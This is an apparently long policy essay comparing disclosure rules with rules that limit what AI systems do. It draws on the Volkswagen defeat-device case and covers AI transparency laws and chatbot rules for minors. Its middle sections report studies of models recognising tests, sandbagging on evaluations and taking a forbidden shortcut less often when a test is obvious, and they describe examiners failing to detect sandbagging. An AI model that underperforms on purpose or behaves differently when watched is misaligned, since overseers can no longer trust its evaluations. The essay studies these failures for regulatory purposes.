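The notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, stated that these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

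In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between diesel cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road. Working on a project for the International Council on Clean Transportation, they fitted portable instruments to the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. This didn't prove that the cars contained a defeat device, because a fault could also have caused the excess pollution. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair, but when California officials tested repaired cars, the emissions were still too high. The company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed a defeat device, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models.

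The notice the EPA issued on 18 September covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, puts the number of cars at nearly half a million.

In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States on buying back or repairing cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. The following year it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

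### Why the regulators won

The road tests mattered because the law set a numerical limit, so a car that emitted many times that limit was a problem whatever Volkswagen's engineers had intended. Regulators could also compare the road results with those from the fixed laboratory test of the same model, and Volkswagen had to explain why they were so different.

Because manufacturers had to declare auxiliary devices, Volkswagen had no good explanation for its software. If the software had a legitimate purpose, such as protecting the engine, the company should have told the EPA about it before selling the cars. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer once the EPA selects a design for investigation. The manufacturer has to show that the design contains no strategy that unnecessarily weakens the emissions controls in normal driving.

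But Volkswagen evaded the law for about six years. The fixed test made cheating easier because engineers knew exactly what their software had to recognise. The duty to declare didn't stop a company willing to leave something out. To detect the cheating, outsiders had to measure the cars in conditions that the software didn't recognise as a test. Even then, as the ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* explains, it is very difficult to prove that a vehicle has a defeat device.

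The ban on defeat devices also supported an existing limit on pollution. Without that limit, manufacturers would have had little reason to cheat on the emissions test. Most AI laws set no limit on how capable a model may be, so a developer that hides a capability is usually withholding information that others need to decide on the model's safeguards, rather than hiding a breach of another rule.

### Four ways a capability can stay hidden

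A concealed AI capability may resemble Volkswagen's software, but it doesn't have to. The table separates four situations by what the developer knows.

| Situation | Closest counterpart in a car | Can a ban on knowingly hiding capabilities reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows about a capability and hides it | Volkswagen's software | Yes, with evidence of what the developer knew |
| The developer openly withholds a capability | A speed limiter described in the manual | There is nothing to punish |
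| Nobody has discovered the capability | A fault that no test has revealed | No |
| The model underperforms on a test | No close counterpart | Only if the developer caused or noticed it |

#### The developer hides it

Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the company reports no worrying results. A ban on false statements clearly covers this. Test records and internal messages would show what the company knew, but an outsider would need a reason to ask for them.

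An outsider would probably need a tip from someone who worked on the tests to learn that a language model has a hidden capability. Outsiders could find the dormant face-recognition software in Meta's glasses by examining the code, but a language model has no list of features to read. Its abilities depend on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces, and people mostly learn what it can do by trying it.

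#### The developer openly withholds it

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

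Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. If a Fable user asked about certain sensitive topics, a weaker model answered instead. This happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the June model's tests and risks, adds that the company told users of its apps which model had answered. Customers who connected their own software received a refusal with a reason.

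If Fable had given bad answers about biology without the notice, a user or tester could have concluded that the underlying model knew little about the subject. One safeguard, against using Fable to speed up the development of other frontier AI models, originally worked differently from the rest. Anthropic changed it within two days of release so that it also passed requests to the weaker model.

Nothing here would violate a ban on misleading statements, but testers still have to examine the right version of the model. A test of Fable measures the model together with its safeguards, which give no protection if somebody steals the weights. The June system card acknowledges that a sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt.

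#### Nobody knows about it

A model may fail at a task until someone gives it better instructions or tools. A developer that reported the failure in good faith didn't lie, even if a customer gets the model to succeed a month later. Punishing false statements therefore can't solve this problem. A law would have to require competent testing, and probably more testing after release, as people find new ways to use the model.

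#### The model underperforms

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that reduced emission controls, but an AI model could underperform on a test without anyone at the company that developed it having planned it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this could happen if training meant to remove dangerous knowledge only suppressed it. The paper also considers developers who deliberately train a model to fail.

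The same test result can therefore occur with or without the developer's intent. If the developer trained the model to fail the test, a rule based on intent applies in principle. If the developer didn't know about the hidden capability, nobody is liable under it, although the danger to the public is the same.

### Do models recognise tests?

Models are good at recognising tests, and newer ones are better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with the UK AI Security Institute, studied this with 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed the records to 12 models and asked each several questions about them, such as whether a conversation seemed to have come about naturally.

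The researchers scored each record from 0 to 1 by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated how often a record from a test scored higher than one from real use, counting ties as half. Random guessing would give 50 percent. The weakest models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 76 percent, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 89 percent. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. All three companies have since released stronger models.

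Some of the score may reflect writing style. In one part of the study, every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by others, and the writer's identity accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues corrected for this only lightly because they had few examples of some kinds of conversation. They also asked the models directly to judge the conversations, so the results don't show how often a model makes this judgment unprompted or acts on it.

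Developers' own reports give some evidence that models can recognize tests. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These figures are a minimum for test awareness, since a model can detect that a situation looks like a test without writing it down. The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 also describes test awareness as significant and not always put into words.

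Anthropic has tried to measure unspoken evaluation awareness by examining activity inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the result from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43 percent of conversations in an automated audit, the examiners found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent.

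This figure doesn't show what the models would have done without this awareness. A model might have been more careful because of the test, or taken more risks because nothing seemed real. cheema objects that Anthropic reported how common the awareness was but gave little or no estimate of its effect, which readers need to judge the other results.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small outside experiment that gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts. This fell to 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

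peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single task. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, in which case the model was partly following an implied instruction. But the result has the same pattern as Volkswagen's emissions, with cleaner behaviour when a test is obvious. It concerns what the model tends to do, whereas sandbagging concerns what it is able to do, and regulators need reliable tests of both.

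Regulators could try an equivalent of the road test by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use. This is harder than checking a car, which produces exhaust on every journey, because some capabilities rarely appear in ordinary use. Developers often hold such records, but they contain users' private conversations. The comparison might work for shortcuts in programming, because people use AI to write programs every day. It would reveal little about biological weapons, since few users seriously ask about them and safeguards block many who do.

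### Can examiners catch a model that underperforms?

Most of the evidence on sandbagging comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. It shows that models can sandbag and how well examiners handle it, but not how often models do it on their own.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment that tested whether models could aim for a particular score. The researchers measured each model's normal accuracy on a broad exam, then told it what lower accuracy to reach. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this kind of underperformance, so examiners can expect the problem to get harder as models improve.

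*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried a method that psychologists use to detect people who fake a memory problem. On a test of 100 questions with two options each, someone who remembers nothing will get about 50 right by guessing. A patient who gets only 20 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. The method didn't work on the small language models in the study. When the researchers told them to do badly, the models tended to favour answers in a particular position in the list, whether or not they were right.

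Taylor and colleagues ran the most realistic trial. One team of researchers prepared five models, two that sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on at least one test and three that did not. A second team had to identify which models sandbagged. After up to 160 hours of work, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that did not sandbag.

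In a second round, the examiners could also train the models, and two of their five verdicts were correct. Their more useful finding was that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from a test restored its full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming.

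The trial had only one team of examiners, so it can't establish how often examiners fail in general. The first team also trained its models directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues point out that this resembles what a dishonest developer would do more than it resembles an accident, and that models which underperform for other reasons might be easier or harder to correct.

The training result may matter more to a legislature than the failed detection. A law could require developers to train a model this way before testing it for dangerous capabilities, and no one would have to decide whether the model had been sandbagging. Like the ban on defeat devices, the duty would not depend on intent. Taylor and colleagues recommend the practice to developers as a short-term measure. But the training requires a correct example, which testers may struggle to produce for a task that no human expert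 can do.

Milder signs also appear in ordinary testing. For some biology tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic used a version that it had trained without the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests. The system card reports that this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the sensitive tasks. Anthropic thought this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. A law can reasonably require this kind of disclosure, because the developer had noticed the problem and others needed to know about it to interpret the scores.

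### What developers have to disclose

#### California

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Its strictest duties apply to large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

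A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it tests for such risks and what it does about them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish the results of its risk assessment and state whether outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that a system card with this information is enough. The law doesn't prescribe a test or a maximum level of capability, so a large developer mostly has to follow the framework it wrote.

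The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers a company that finds a dangerous capability and denies it. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that didn't know about a capability, or didn't notice that its model was underperforming, could usually use this exemption.

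The exemption is hard to avoid if a law punishes statements, because honest assessments change. Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour rose in 2026 from very low to low. The company wrote in its August risk report that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. If every revision made the earlier statement illegal, developers would have a strong reason never to revise one. The word "reasonable" still lets prosecutors challenge some statements. A company that knows its model recognises tests, but reports the scores without disclosing this, may have trouble defending its report as reasonable.

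SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Mayer Brown, these include cases where a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. This exclusion is sensible, since companies might otherwise avoid running those tests. The provision might cover a model that deliberately failed an ordinary biology test, but a company could argue that such a test is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

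The people who run the tests are the most likely to reveal a lie. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, which weakens the law if a company hires outside specialists to examine its models. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, which is tiny compared with what Volkswagen paid.

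#### New York

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it brought the act closer to California's law. The amendments define large developers by California's $500 million revenue threshold instead of by computing power. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

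Every frontier developer, large or small, has to publish a basic report with each new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the report includes the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer could report all of this accurately without mentioning a dangerous capability, because a model may have uses that the developer did not intend.

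The act also prohibits false or misleading statements, so it should cover the same lies as California's law. Its main advantage is a new office within the state's financial regulator that can make further rules. If the act's wording allows it, the office could ask for more useful information, such as whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

#### The European Union

The EU comes closest to regulating sandbagging directly. Its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the later code on marking AI-generated content, has a safety chapter for providers of the most advanced models. Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's serious risks. They also agree to test in ways that minimise the chance of missing a capability, and the code mentions sandbagging as something the tests must guard against.

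Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires these providers to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information.

The duty to evaluate covers more than a ban on lying does, because a provider that tested carelessly could be at fault even if everything in its report was true. This gives the law some influence over capabilities that nobody has discovered and over models that underperform. But the standard is good practice, which changes quickly in this field, and Taylor and colleagues' examiners mostly failed despite a serious effort. A regulator would find it hard to blame a company for missing something that leading specialists also missed.

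### Should the public know?

A developer could object that an honest report on a dangerous model is also useful to criminals. They can learn from it which model to misuse and which company's weights to steal, and a detailed enough report could help them carry out an attack. Carmakers don't have this problem, because knowing that a car emits too much nitrogen oxide doesn't help anyone do much harm.

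The objection is strong against publishing details but weaker against publishing a general finding. Anthropic's June system card states that the company treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It also describes an exercise in which teams used the model to plan how to defend rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. The public can learn a lot about the model's ability from these findings without learning how to make a weapon.

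The rest can go to a regulator alone. California already requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The law firm ZwillGen notes that developers can remove passages from public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

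Confidential disclosure answers most of the objection, but it makes mistakes harder to notice. West Virginia University's researchers could check Volkswagen's emissions because they could get the cars and knew the legal limit. Outside researchers can't check a report they aren't allowed to read, and they may not have access to an internal model. Companies could also overuse the trade-secret exception to hide embarrassing results.

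The regulator therefore has to be able to do what outsiders can't. An emergency office that receives only a summary has to take the developer's word, much as the EPA did when it relied on Volkswagen's declarations. Giving a public body access to the model would be better. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release, and Anthropic's June system card reports the institute's findings on cybersecurity and the model's behaviour. But in the sandbagging trial, which Taylor and several others at the institute helped run, the examiners misjudged three of the five models even when they could look inside them and train them on a few examples.

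## What happens when lawmakers regulate what the AI does instead?

A rule about what an AI does applies regardless of what the company admits or what its users know. Several such rules now apply to AI or soon will. The EU bans apps that undress people in photos and most software that infers people's emotions at work or in school. New York has listed twelve kinds of features that chatbots may not offer children.

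These laws cover harms that no notice would prevent. They work best when lawmakers can describe the harm precisely, as they can with a fake nude picture. Emotional dependence is harder to describe, so New York's law uses words such as "flattery" that also fit plenty of harmless conversation. Some laws also require a regulator to show what a general-purpose model can do, which even expert testers find difficult.

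### Pictures that a label can't fix

Suppose a boy uploads a classmate's holiday photo to a website, which returns a realistic picture of her naked. Labelling the picture as AI-made would be accurate, but she would still be humiliated. The EU's ban on such tools began to apply on 2 December 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said that day that removing the content afterwards, or being transparent about it, "is not nearly enough" (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

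The ban followed worldwide anger over nude images that the chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. Its text is in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A second provision covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not supply a system that produces either kind of material if

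1. producing it is the system's intended purpose, or
2. the system's design or capabilities make it a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the company has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and correct known misuse.

The second condition covers general image generators, but it doesn't ban the capability itself. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which set out the legislature's reasons, companies may still develop systems capable of making such pictures. They may not release them without safeguards, such as training the system to refuse or filtering what it produces. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make the material unlikely enough. A single clever workaround therefore shouldn't put a company in breach, but a trick anyone can repeat might, especially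 if the company knows about it and does nothing.

The ban blocks few legitimate uses because it covers only a narrow kind of result. The recitals leave room for medical imaging, cartoons, nudes of people who don't exist, and apps that let people try on clothes. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaching Article 50.

The ban on *using* such a system applies only to deployers who set out to make the forbidden material. The boy with the holiday photo is a private individual, so he is presumably not a deployer. Criminal law would have to deal with him, and the recitals confirm that the ban doesn't prevent this.

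#### The first day

Mantzarlis and Shultz's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only one to have disappeared seemed to be governed by Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

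One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but the journalists' test suggests why it may be slow. To avoid using anyone's photo without consent, they uploaded a realistic AI-generated image of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban protects only identifiable people, and this person didn't exist, so the test didn't quite show that the sites broke the law. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or legally protecting tests on real photos that people donate for the purpose.

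The sites seem to respond to the law mainly with a box that users tick to confirm they have consent, much like the export waiver in the Spy Shops case. Regulators may have an easier case than the failed test suggests. Under the recitals, a system intended for such pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture, and a tick from the uploader doesn't demonstrate that person's consent.

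Closing a site doesn't remove the software behind it. At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for others to download. Regulators may achieve more by targeting the businesses that keep the sites running and bring them visitors. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta had run ads for the platform behind one site. On the first day, the European Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Meta, Google Search and the Apple and Google app stores what they were doing to keep the apps from spreading.

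### Emotions at work and at school

Article 50 of the AI Act lets companies use emotion recognition in many places if they tell people about it, but the Act bans the technology at work and in education, except for medical and safety purposes. A call centre that scores its employees' voices for cheerfulness could put up a notice, but employees who need the job can't do much about the scoring. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, identifies this imbalance of power as the main reason for the ban. The Act's drafters also doubted that the technology had a sound scientific basis, and telling an employee about the software doesn't correct the result if it wrongly marks her as angry.

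The Commission's guidelines interpret the ban broadly and the exceptions narrowly. "Workplace" includes job interviews, and "education" includes admissions. An employer can't use the medical exception to monitor staff for stress or burnout, or the safety exception to prevent fraud. Software that detects when a pilot is tired stays legal because the Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion.

The boundaries of the ban are not entirely clear. It mentions emotions but not intentions, so it may not cover software that predicts from an employee's face in meetings that she is about to resign, though the Dutch data protection authority thinks it does. A shop is allowed to read its customers' emotions even if staff walk past the same camera, as long as it doesn't track the staff. Nobody has settled whether the ban covers a tool that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer how the speakers feel.

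A larger gap is that the ban covers only biometric data, such as faces and voices. The guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text. The call centre could have a language model rate its employees' emails instead of analysing their voices, and it would learn much the same thing. Data protection law may help. In the Budapest Bank case of 2022, the Hungarian authority told a bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, even though the authority did not classify them as biometric data.

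### When a user is in crisis

A function rule can also require a system to do something. All twelve state laws on companion chatbots require operators to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and to refer the user to crisis services. Tobey and colleagues note that an operator usually can't offer a chatbot in the state without a protocol for doing this. Some of the laws also cover other emergencies, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

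If a user writes that she wants to die, a reminder that she is talking to software does little for her, but a crisis line's phone number might help. Regulators can also test compliance easily, by typing such a message and reading the reply. It is harder to test whether a chatbot detects suicidal thoughts that a user only hints at.

A company could meet a basic duty by showing the same hotline number every time, even to someone who has ignored it ten times. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon therefore require companies to escalate their response when the signs are repeated or severe. Oregon's law is the most demanding, because if a user keeps talking about suicide after the chatbot has given them the number, the company must use clinical best practices to decide what else the chatbot does.

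Nevada, Utah and Illinois were the first states to pass laws specifically about mental health chatbots, and at least five more have followed. Like several of the companion chatbot laws, they restrict chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals or as able to provide licensed care. This is mainly a concealment rule, because it targets a false claim. A chatbot could truthfully say it isn't a therapist and still talk with a user every week about their childhood, as a therapist might. Connecticut goes further for children. With tightly defined exceptions, it forbids companies to offer them a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot can offer mental health services.

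### What a chatbot may do with a child

Most of the twelve states require "reasonable measures" to protect minors. Companies have to try to block sexual content, avoid rewards that keep children talking, and stop the chatbot from discouraging children from asking adults for help. A company that makes a sensible effort probably complies even if its chatbot sometimes fails.

Connecticut uses a stricter test. According to Tobey and colleagues, a company may not offer a minor a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" any of the harmful interactions on the state's list, which is longer than other states' lists. The test is appealing because it can apply before a child gets hurt. But a chatbot built on a language model can produce almost any text if somebody tries hard enough, so the test, read literally, would rule out nearly all such chatbots.

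The words "reasonably foreseeable" presumably narrow it to what might happen when a child uses the product. But suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations and its chatbot encourages self-harm in one of them. The company can then foresee that the chatbot is capable of this, while a competitor that ran no tests can claim it had no idea. A court could find that the competitor should have known. The EU's nudification ban handles this better because it takes into account whether the bad result is reproducible and whether the company's safeguards are adequate, so a rare failure that leads to a repair isn't automatically a breach.

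#### California's second attempt

California nearly adopted a capability test in 2025. *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have banned companion chatbots for children if they were "foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm or violence. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was not aimed at the benefits of chatbots for learning, and her office's *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* describes the target as "simply the harm". The state Senate narrowed the bill to the worst behaviour.

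Governor Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 243, which requires notices and reminders. Some technology industry groups had come to support SB 243 as the milder alternative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, though others opposed both. SB 243 also requires a crisis protocol and bars chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, so it isn't purely a disclosure law. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the next bill, Newsom promised to develop a bill that would let young people use AI safely.

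That bill, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, passed in 2026 with support from both parties. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, California's new rules require companies whose companion chatbots children can use to assess the risks in writing, check users' ages, publish a child safety policy, limit advertising and the use of data, and set defaults that only a parent can change. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the children's online safety laws Newsom signed also limit chatbot sessions.

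Many of these duties are easier to check than a capability. A regulator can see whether a risk assessment exists or whether a child can change a setting. But a company could complete all the paperwork and still run a chatbot that children become dependent on. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) notes that a child or parent can sue an operator for harm caused by a violation. Public prosecutors can also enforce the law.

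#### New York's twelve features

New York describes the forbidden behaviour directly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S9051B, lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. A chatbot may not do any of the following with a minor:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user or the role of an authority figure, or deceive minors about being a machine
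- present personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the user, or raise the user's emotions without being asked
- use health or personal information that it learned more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
- promote suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourage secrecy or isolation, put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails, or produce sexually explicit material
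- simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general adds by regulation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026. According to its text, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, although *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, mentions a news report that gave 1 June. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations in a long conversation. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

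Chatbots are exempt if a company offers them solely for (1) customer service, (2) research, technical help or efficiency improvements, or (3) its own internal use. The first two exemptions apply only if the chatbot is *unable* to respond on other topics. Emma, the chatbot that sells running shoes, would lose its exemption if a teenager could get it to discuss her parents' divorce.

### What New York's approach costs

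The Business Council, which represents employers in New York, opposed an earlier version of the law in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. Legislators met some of its objections by removing a ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" or "me" and a provision allowing private lawsuits with punitive damages, which left enforcement to the attorney general. Several other objections still apply to the final law.

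Some terms in the final law are vague. The Business Council gives the example of an AI tutor that tells a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer," which could count as a personal opinion, flattery or both. The words alone don't settle the matter, because the praise is useful to a child only if the answer was good. An investigator could give the tutor one strong essay and one weak one and see whether it praised both equally. The attorney general can write rules and could adopt a test like this, but companies currently have only the word "flattery" to guide them.

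The twelve-hour limit on memory is precise, but it covers too much. An AI tutor may not use what a pupil told it last week about her dyslexia. More seriously, a chatbot may not take into account that a girl told it last night that she wanted to die. The limit has no exception for safety, while Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to respond more strongly to users who show repeated signs of crisis. New York's own crisis protocol remains in force alongside the new law, and a court would probably try to reconcile the two. Until then, a cautious company might have its chatbot respond to each crisis as if it were the user's first.

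The law defines a "covered AI companion" as generative AI that people can write or speak to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The earlier bill used nearly the same definition for an "advanced chatbot". The definition fits the big general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, and those assistants can't use the exemptions for research or technical help because they answer questions on any topic. Bot Mutiny considers the question unsettled. There is no exemption for education either.

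A company may offer the listed features only if it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. A user's own statement counts only if she says she *is* a minor. An adult who wants a chatbot to remember her diabetes or tell her which of two poems it prefers must therefore pass an age check. To make this less intrusive, the law requires at least one method that doesn't need official identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and companies must delete the information afterwards. The Business Council argued that the age check contradicts another part of the law, which treats users as minors only if the company *actually knows* they are. The two rules can work together, because a company is in breach if it never checks, but not if it checks properly and is fooled by a 16-year-old.

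Alex Bores, who sponsored the law in the state Assembly, replied that lawmakers had to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Raine was a teenager whose family alleges that he died by suicide because of his interactions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT isn't marketed as a companion, so a law limited to companion apps could have missed that case. This is a good reason for a definition broad enough to cover general-purpose assistants, but it doesn't address the complaint about flattery or the twelve-hour limit. The Assembly still passed the bill unanimously.

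The Business Council also wanted a defence for companies that disclose. It objected that a chatbot could say "I am an AI" in every interaction and still break the law, and it claimed that excusing such a chatbot "would not weaken child safety". The defence would let a company keep every feature on the list as long as its chatbot disclosed that it was an AI. The evidence on labels makes the Council's claim hard to believe. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a constant AI banner had no detectable effect on how a flattering chatbot influenced adults, and there is little reason to expect children to resist it better.

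### A 15-year-old and her companion

Suppose Nora, a 15-year-old in New York, talks to a companion chatbot called Theo every evening. Theo's first message says that it is an AI, a reminder appears every three hours, and Theo confirms this if she asks. Theo also tells her that her friends don't understand her the way it does, that she doesn't need to tell her parents about their chats, and that it feels sad when she leaves. After four months, she has stopped seeing her friends.

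Under a use rule, Nora's parents would have to show that somebody did something harmful to her. No person wrote Theo's messages, so her parents would probably have to blame the company for how it designed or supervised the product. The company would blame her shyness, her new school and everything else that happened in those four months. Even if her parents won, the ruling would come long after she had lost her friends.

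A rule against concealing an AI's identity wouldn't apply, since Theo has never pretended to be human. A broader rule might cover Theo's claim to feel sad, because the company can't show that it does. But the company could delete that line and keep the rest, including "You can always talk to me instead," which contains no obvious lie and may do as much to keep Nora at home.

The company has also met a typical disclosure duty. It gave the notice and the reminders, and Nora believed them. A better duty would make the company reveal what it told Theo to do. If Theo's instructions included "keep the user talking as long as possible", she might see the conversations differently, as many adults in an experiment did when they read a campaign chatbot's instructions. Her parents certainly would. But Nora is lonely and likes Theo, and the adults in the experiment had no such attachment to the chatbot.

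New York's function rule applies to what Theo does. Its list includes encouraging secrecy and isolation, and claiming human emotions. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that Nora was deceived or that Theo caused her loneliness. An investigator can open an account, skip any age check and chat for a few evenings. If Theo behaves as it did with Nora, the transcript provides most of the evidence the state needs. In Connecticut, the same transcript could help to show what Theo was capable of, but a lawyer would still have to connect it to the state's list and show that the company could have foreseen the behavior.

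The rule has limits even here. If Nora passed the age check with her older sister's help, the company might not be liable. She could also move to an app whose foreign operator ignores New York law. The law that stops Theo from isolating her would also stop a well-designed chatbot from asking the next day how her exam went.

### Concealment and function rules compared

The table compares the two kinds of rule on the problems that have come up in these laws.

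| | Concealment rules | Function rules |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must prove | That people would be misled or wouldn't notice, and under some laws that the company intended this | That the system does the forbidden thing, or foreseeably could |
| Harms missed | Harm to people who know the facts, such as Nora | Harm that nobody thought to list |
| Lawful uses lost | Few, mainly those that depend on pretence | Few if the forbidden result is narrow, many if the terms are vague |
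| Ease of evasion | Add a notice that changes nothing, or hide so well that nobody complains | Switch to a method the law doesn't mention, get past the age check, or operate from abroad |
| Ageing as technology changes | Fairly well, if the test is what people can notice | Well if the law describes a result, badly if it describes a technique |
| Protection of bystanders | Only if the signal reaches them and they can act on it | Good if the law protects whoever is affected, poor if it protects only users |

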